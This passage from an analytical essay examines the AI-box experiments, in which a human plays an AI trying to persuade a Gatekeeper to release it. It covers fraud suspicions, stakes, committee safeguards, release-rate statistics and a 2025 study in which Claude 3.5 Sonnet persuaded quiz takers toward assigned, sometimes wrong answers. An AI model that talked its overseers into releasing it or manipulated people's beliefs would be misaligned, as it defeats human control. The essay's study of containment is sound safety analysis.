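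Anders Sandberg thought role-play might supply the motive Finney found missing, since a good setting would give the players reasons to keep the AI in. He suggested adding a committee of Gatekeepers or an audience. He was afraid his own gaming group would make it too easy, because at their last session they had accepted a proposal from a posthuman with a bad reputation. Sandberg thought the point of such a scenario was to understand the situation, whoever won. He admitted that his posthuman, which had no restrictions, had frightened the players but was not much use for planning.

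### Secrecy and the suspicion of fraud

Outside the lists, some people didn't believe the reported results. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky quotes several posts forwarded to him from the forums of the comedy website Something Awful. One writer called him "the scariest person the internet has ever introduced me to". Another was reminded of the Second Foundation, the secret masters of psychology in Isaac Asimov's novels. A third could not see why anyone would take the AI player seriously with $10 at stake, and concluded that either the tests were fakes or Yudkowsky had "creepy mind-control powers".

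Yudkowsky enjoyed these reactions. He thought the writers were tempted to deny the data because the feat seemed impossible to them. Their suspicion was not unreasonable if they started from that belief. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the players faked both results, and expects a sincere Gatekeeper to give in once in a hundred games. Two honest wins in a row then have a probability of 1 in 10,000, so fakery is about a hundred times likelier than honesty. If the reader instead expects a sincere Gatekeeper to give in three times out of ten, the probability of two honest wins is 9%, and honesty is about nine times likelier than fakery.

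People who already thought a gatekeeper might release the AI will tend to believe the announced result, while people who found that unbelievable will tend to suspect a trick. This is a problem for Yudkowsky, who wanted to convince the second group.

A poster called gambler1650 made the fullest case for suspicion, in Byzantine Laser's thread *The AI Box Experiment* on the forum of Eclipse Phase, a science-fiction role-playing game. Writing "as a scientist", gambler1650 pointed out that one person could have used two accounts, or two people could have agreed to pretend. Nobody had published the logs, or even excerpts. gambler1650 also found it odd to hide the method, since anyone truly worried about an AI talking its way out should want people to know how it could do so.

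Arenamontanus, another poster in the thread, knew some of the people involved and found them very sincere. He said they might be wrong or biased, but he did not think Yudkowsky had invented the games. He added that readers would now have to decide whether to trust him too. Because what happened in the games is secret, outsiders have to decide whose word to trust.

Yudkowsky's losses are better evidence against collusion than his friends' opinions of him. Carl Shulman, the Gatekeeper who let him out in the third game, later argued that if Yudkowsky had won by collusion, he would hardly have accepted two more games for large sums and lost them. Yudkowsky evidently thought he could win those games, and he reported both losses himself. This is a good argument that he didn't habitually fake games, but it is weaker for the two games of 2002, when he was risking only $10 and $20.

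Even a sceptic who trusts the players can't tell why a Gatekeeper released the AI. *AI-box experiment*, an article on the sceptical website RationalWiki, objects that keeping the logs secret goes against the methods of science. With a log, other people could look for a bribe, a misunderstanding of the rules, or a Gatekeeper who gave in for a reason that would not apply to a real AI. A reader of Datawitch's account of losing to Ra suggested a compromise in which a trusted third party would read the log and answer a few questions about it, such as whether the AI party had offered a real-world bribe. This would keep the players' embarrassing remarks private. It would also preserve most of what Yudkowsky wanted from the secrecy rule, because doubters still could not study the winning argument.

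Yudkowsky never claimed that the games met scientific standards. On his page of rules, he warns that although he sometimes calls the AI box an experiment, the results are "strictly anecdotal evidence", and that whether this is better than no evidence is "between you and your philosophy of science". Arenamontanus wanted somebody to run the experiment properly, with transcripts, edited where necessary, and a peer-reviewed paper. He thought this unlikely to happen because the people best placed to do it had already convinced themselves and preferred to work on other problems.

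### Who the Gatekeepers were

Russell and McFadzean both belonged to SL4, the mailing list Yudkowsky created. They probably already knew his arguments about AI and took the subject seriously enough to spend an evening on it. Such people may be easier for him to persuade than a stranger who thinks the subject is silly. A LessWrong reader with no connection to Yudkowsky's institute remarked that persuading an outsider would count for more than persuading Shulman.

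Yudkowsky's own entry requirement worked in the opposite direction, because he wanted advocates of boxing who could not imagine being persuaded. They were the right group for his purpose, since they were the ones claiming that boxing would work. But they are a poor guide to how other keepers would behave, such as the guards in Brian Atkins's company vault, who might have no views about AI and strict orders not to chat.

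### What a Gatekeeper had to lose

A Gatekeeper who gives in loses only $10, so a real keeper, who on Yudkowsky's view might lose everything, could be expected to try harder. The later games seem to support this objection, since Yudkowsky did worse once the Gatekeepers had thousands of dollars at stake. Shulman, the exception, said he had intended to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone who had a meaningful reason outside the game to win.

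Russell Wallace kept Yudkowsky in the box, but he too said he had cared more about finding out what would happen than about the money. If both men described themselves correctly, their attitude to the money does not explain why their games ended differently.

The keeper of a real box would also have stronger reasons to open it. The cure for cancer that a Gatekeeper must pretend to have received would save actual patients. Shulman, who had pressed the point about stakes, granted that the benefits of releasing a real AI would be as real as the dangers. Another LessWrong reader went further and argued that a bet spoils the game, because a Gatekeeper who comes to believe that release would be best for the imagined world still has a financial reason to refuse. On this view, a game with no money is the most realistic kind, provided the Gatekeeper can really enter into the situation.

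Datawitch, who played to win and lost, listed other ways in which the game is easier for the Gatekeeper than the real job would be. The Gatekeeper has to hold out for only two hours, against a human who cannot leave the box without the Gatekeeper's agreement. Datawitch thought that a human win under these handicaps was at least weak evidence that a superintelligence could get out, but did not claim that the handicaps exactly balance the low stakes. That seems about right. The low stakes make the games a bad measure of how often a frightened keeper would yield, but nobody has shown that such a keeper would always refuse.

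### One keeper or an institution

A colleague of Arenamontanus offered prisons as a counterexample. Many prisoners presumably argue for their release, but very few get out by arguing with a guard. The guard works inside a system that can punish disloyalty, check decisions and enforce rules. Byzantine Laser added that a guard who wanted to help a prisoner would still have to get them past someone at the front door who has no particular interest in that prisoner. Decivre, another poster, pointed out that prison therapists talk to inmates all the time but do not carry the keys.

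The protocol has the same person talk to the AI and hold the key to the box. In Yudkowsky's own dialogue, Person1 had proposed a box with several programmers outside it, and Jimmy Wales had said in 2001 that he would carry no key. Either arrangement would be harder for an AI to talk its way out of than the game Yudkowsky played. His page suggests testing committees, but he said he did not have time to run such games himself.

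How much a committee helps depends on who can open the box. Suppose there are five keepers and each has a 10% chance of giving in, independently of the others. If all five must agree, the chance of a release is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If any one of them can open the box alone, the chance is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, roughly four times the chance with a single keeper. The keepers would not be independent, though, because they would all be listening to the same AI and talking to each other. In one variant on Yudkowsky's page, committee members may free the AI only in unison, but each is physically able to do it alone, and the AI can talk to each of them in secret.

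The prison comparison also has limits. Arenamontanus noted that the AI might not need anyone to release it if people outside ran its programs or followed its innocent-looking advice. He suggested passing its answers to someone other than the person asking the questions, to widen the loop of control. Prisons also release people, and King Shere, another poster, thought parole boards reflected badly on human judgement because unreformed criminals sometimes convince them. Decivre answered that no amount of charm helps a prisoner serving life without parole. That is true, but giving an AI the same sentence means giving up on ever releasing it, as in Carl Feynman's permanent jail.

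Defenders of the games can reply that critics who prefer institutional safeguards, such as divided keys and a second guard, have changed the subject, because Yudkowsky was answering people who said that no conversation could persuade them. The reply is fair to the 2002 games, but it means that we can learn little from them about a box whose designers already expect individual keepers to be persuadable. Shulman took roughly this position. He had let the AI out himself and continued to favour boxing as one safeguard among others, especially for systems only modestly smarter than people.

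### What one release can refute

Before his game, McFadzean said that nothing Yudkowsky could say would make him let the AI out. He let it out, and that one game was enough to show he was wrong about himself, because refuting a claim that something will never happen takes only one counterexample, not a random sample. The result also counts against his belief about a transhuman AI, which could type anything that Yudkowsky typed.

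The result does not show that the next person who says the same thing would also give in. Wallace refused throughout, and some other Gatekeeper might refuse a far better persuader. Yudkowsky had argued that if a human could persuade a Gatekeeper, a transhuman AI could too. Even if that is sound, it shows only that such an AI could persuade the people a human had persuaded. Claiming that it could persuade everybody, or most people, requires knowing how often Gatekeepers give in.

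Five games provide almost no information about that. The uncertainty is usually expressed as a 95% exact interval, which excludes release rates so low or so high that a result at least as extreme as the real one would have had less than a 2.5% chance. For two releases in two games, the lower end is the rate *r* for which *r*² = 0.025, or about 16%. The upper end is 100%, because Gatekeepers who always gave in would produce the same result.

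| Games | Releases | 95% exact interval for the release rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The two games of 2002 | 2 of 2 | about 16% to 100% |
| The three later games | 1 of 3 | about 1% to 91% |
| All five | 3 of 5 | about 15% to 95% |

If the reports are honest, the games are strong evidence against a release rate of 1% or less among the sort of people who played. But the results are consistent with either one in six Gatekeepers giving in or nearly all of them.

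The figures also cannot show that money affected the outcomes. If the stakes had no effect and three of the five games were going to end in release, there would be a 3 in 10 chance that both of the 2002 games were among those three.

Even these wide intervals depend on treating the games as independent draws from one population with one fixed release rate, but nobody chose the players at random. Yudkowsky picked the first two for their opinions, and the later ones approached him with offers of money. The stakes changed between the second game and the third. McFadzean knew that Russell had given in, and Yudkowsky presumably learned something each time he played. He also stopped because he had started to lose, so the number of games depended on the results. Because Yudkowsky played the AI in all five games, even a perfectly measured release rate would be his, not the rate for human persuaders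 in general.

For security, the exact rate may matter less than whether it is close to zero. One LessWrong reader argued that if an AI has even a 1% chance of talking its way out, no other feature of the box can make it more than 99% secure. Shulman agreed that a small chance of persuasion would be a real weakness, but replied that designers could make the AI less likely to try, for instance by punishing failed attempts or rewarding good behaviour.

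### Other games and later experiments

Other people have also played the AI. Justin Corwin played 26 games, with no time limit and against people he had approached himself, and got out in many but not all of them. Tuxedage reported three wins and three losses as of the end of 2013. These games make it harder to believe that only Yudkowsky could get out, but averaging them with his would not be meaningful, because the rules and opponents differed and players may not have reported every game.

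Researchers have since measured persuasion under much better conditions, though on easier tasks. In a 2025 experiment with more than 1,200 participants, people answered trivia questions and questions about near-future events while a persuader argued for an assigned answer, which was sometimes wrong. The persuader was either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model that newer models have since surpassed. The researchers paid bonuses to successful human persuaders and to accurate quiz takers. The quiz takers chose the assigned answer about 68% of the time when the model argued for it and about 60% of the time when a person did. This is direct evidence that an AI can be more persuasive than motivated people, which Yudkowsky could only assume in 2002. But the quiz takers were often unsure of the answer and had good reason to listen to someone who might know it, whereas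 a Gatekeeper has decided beforehand to refuse and collects the money by refusing until the time is up.
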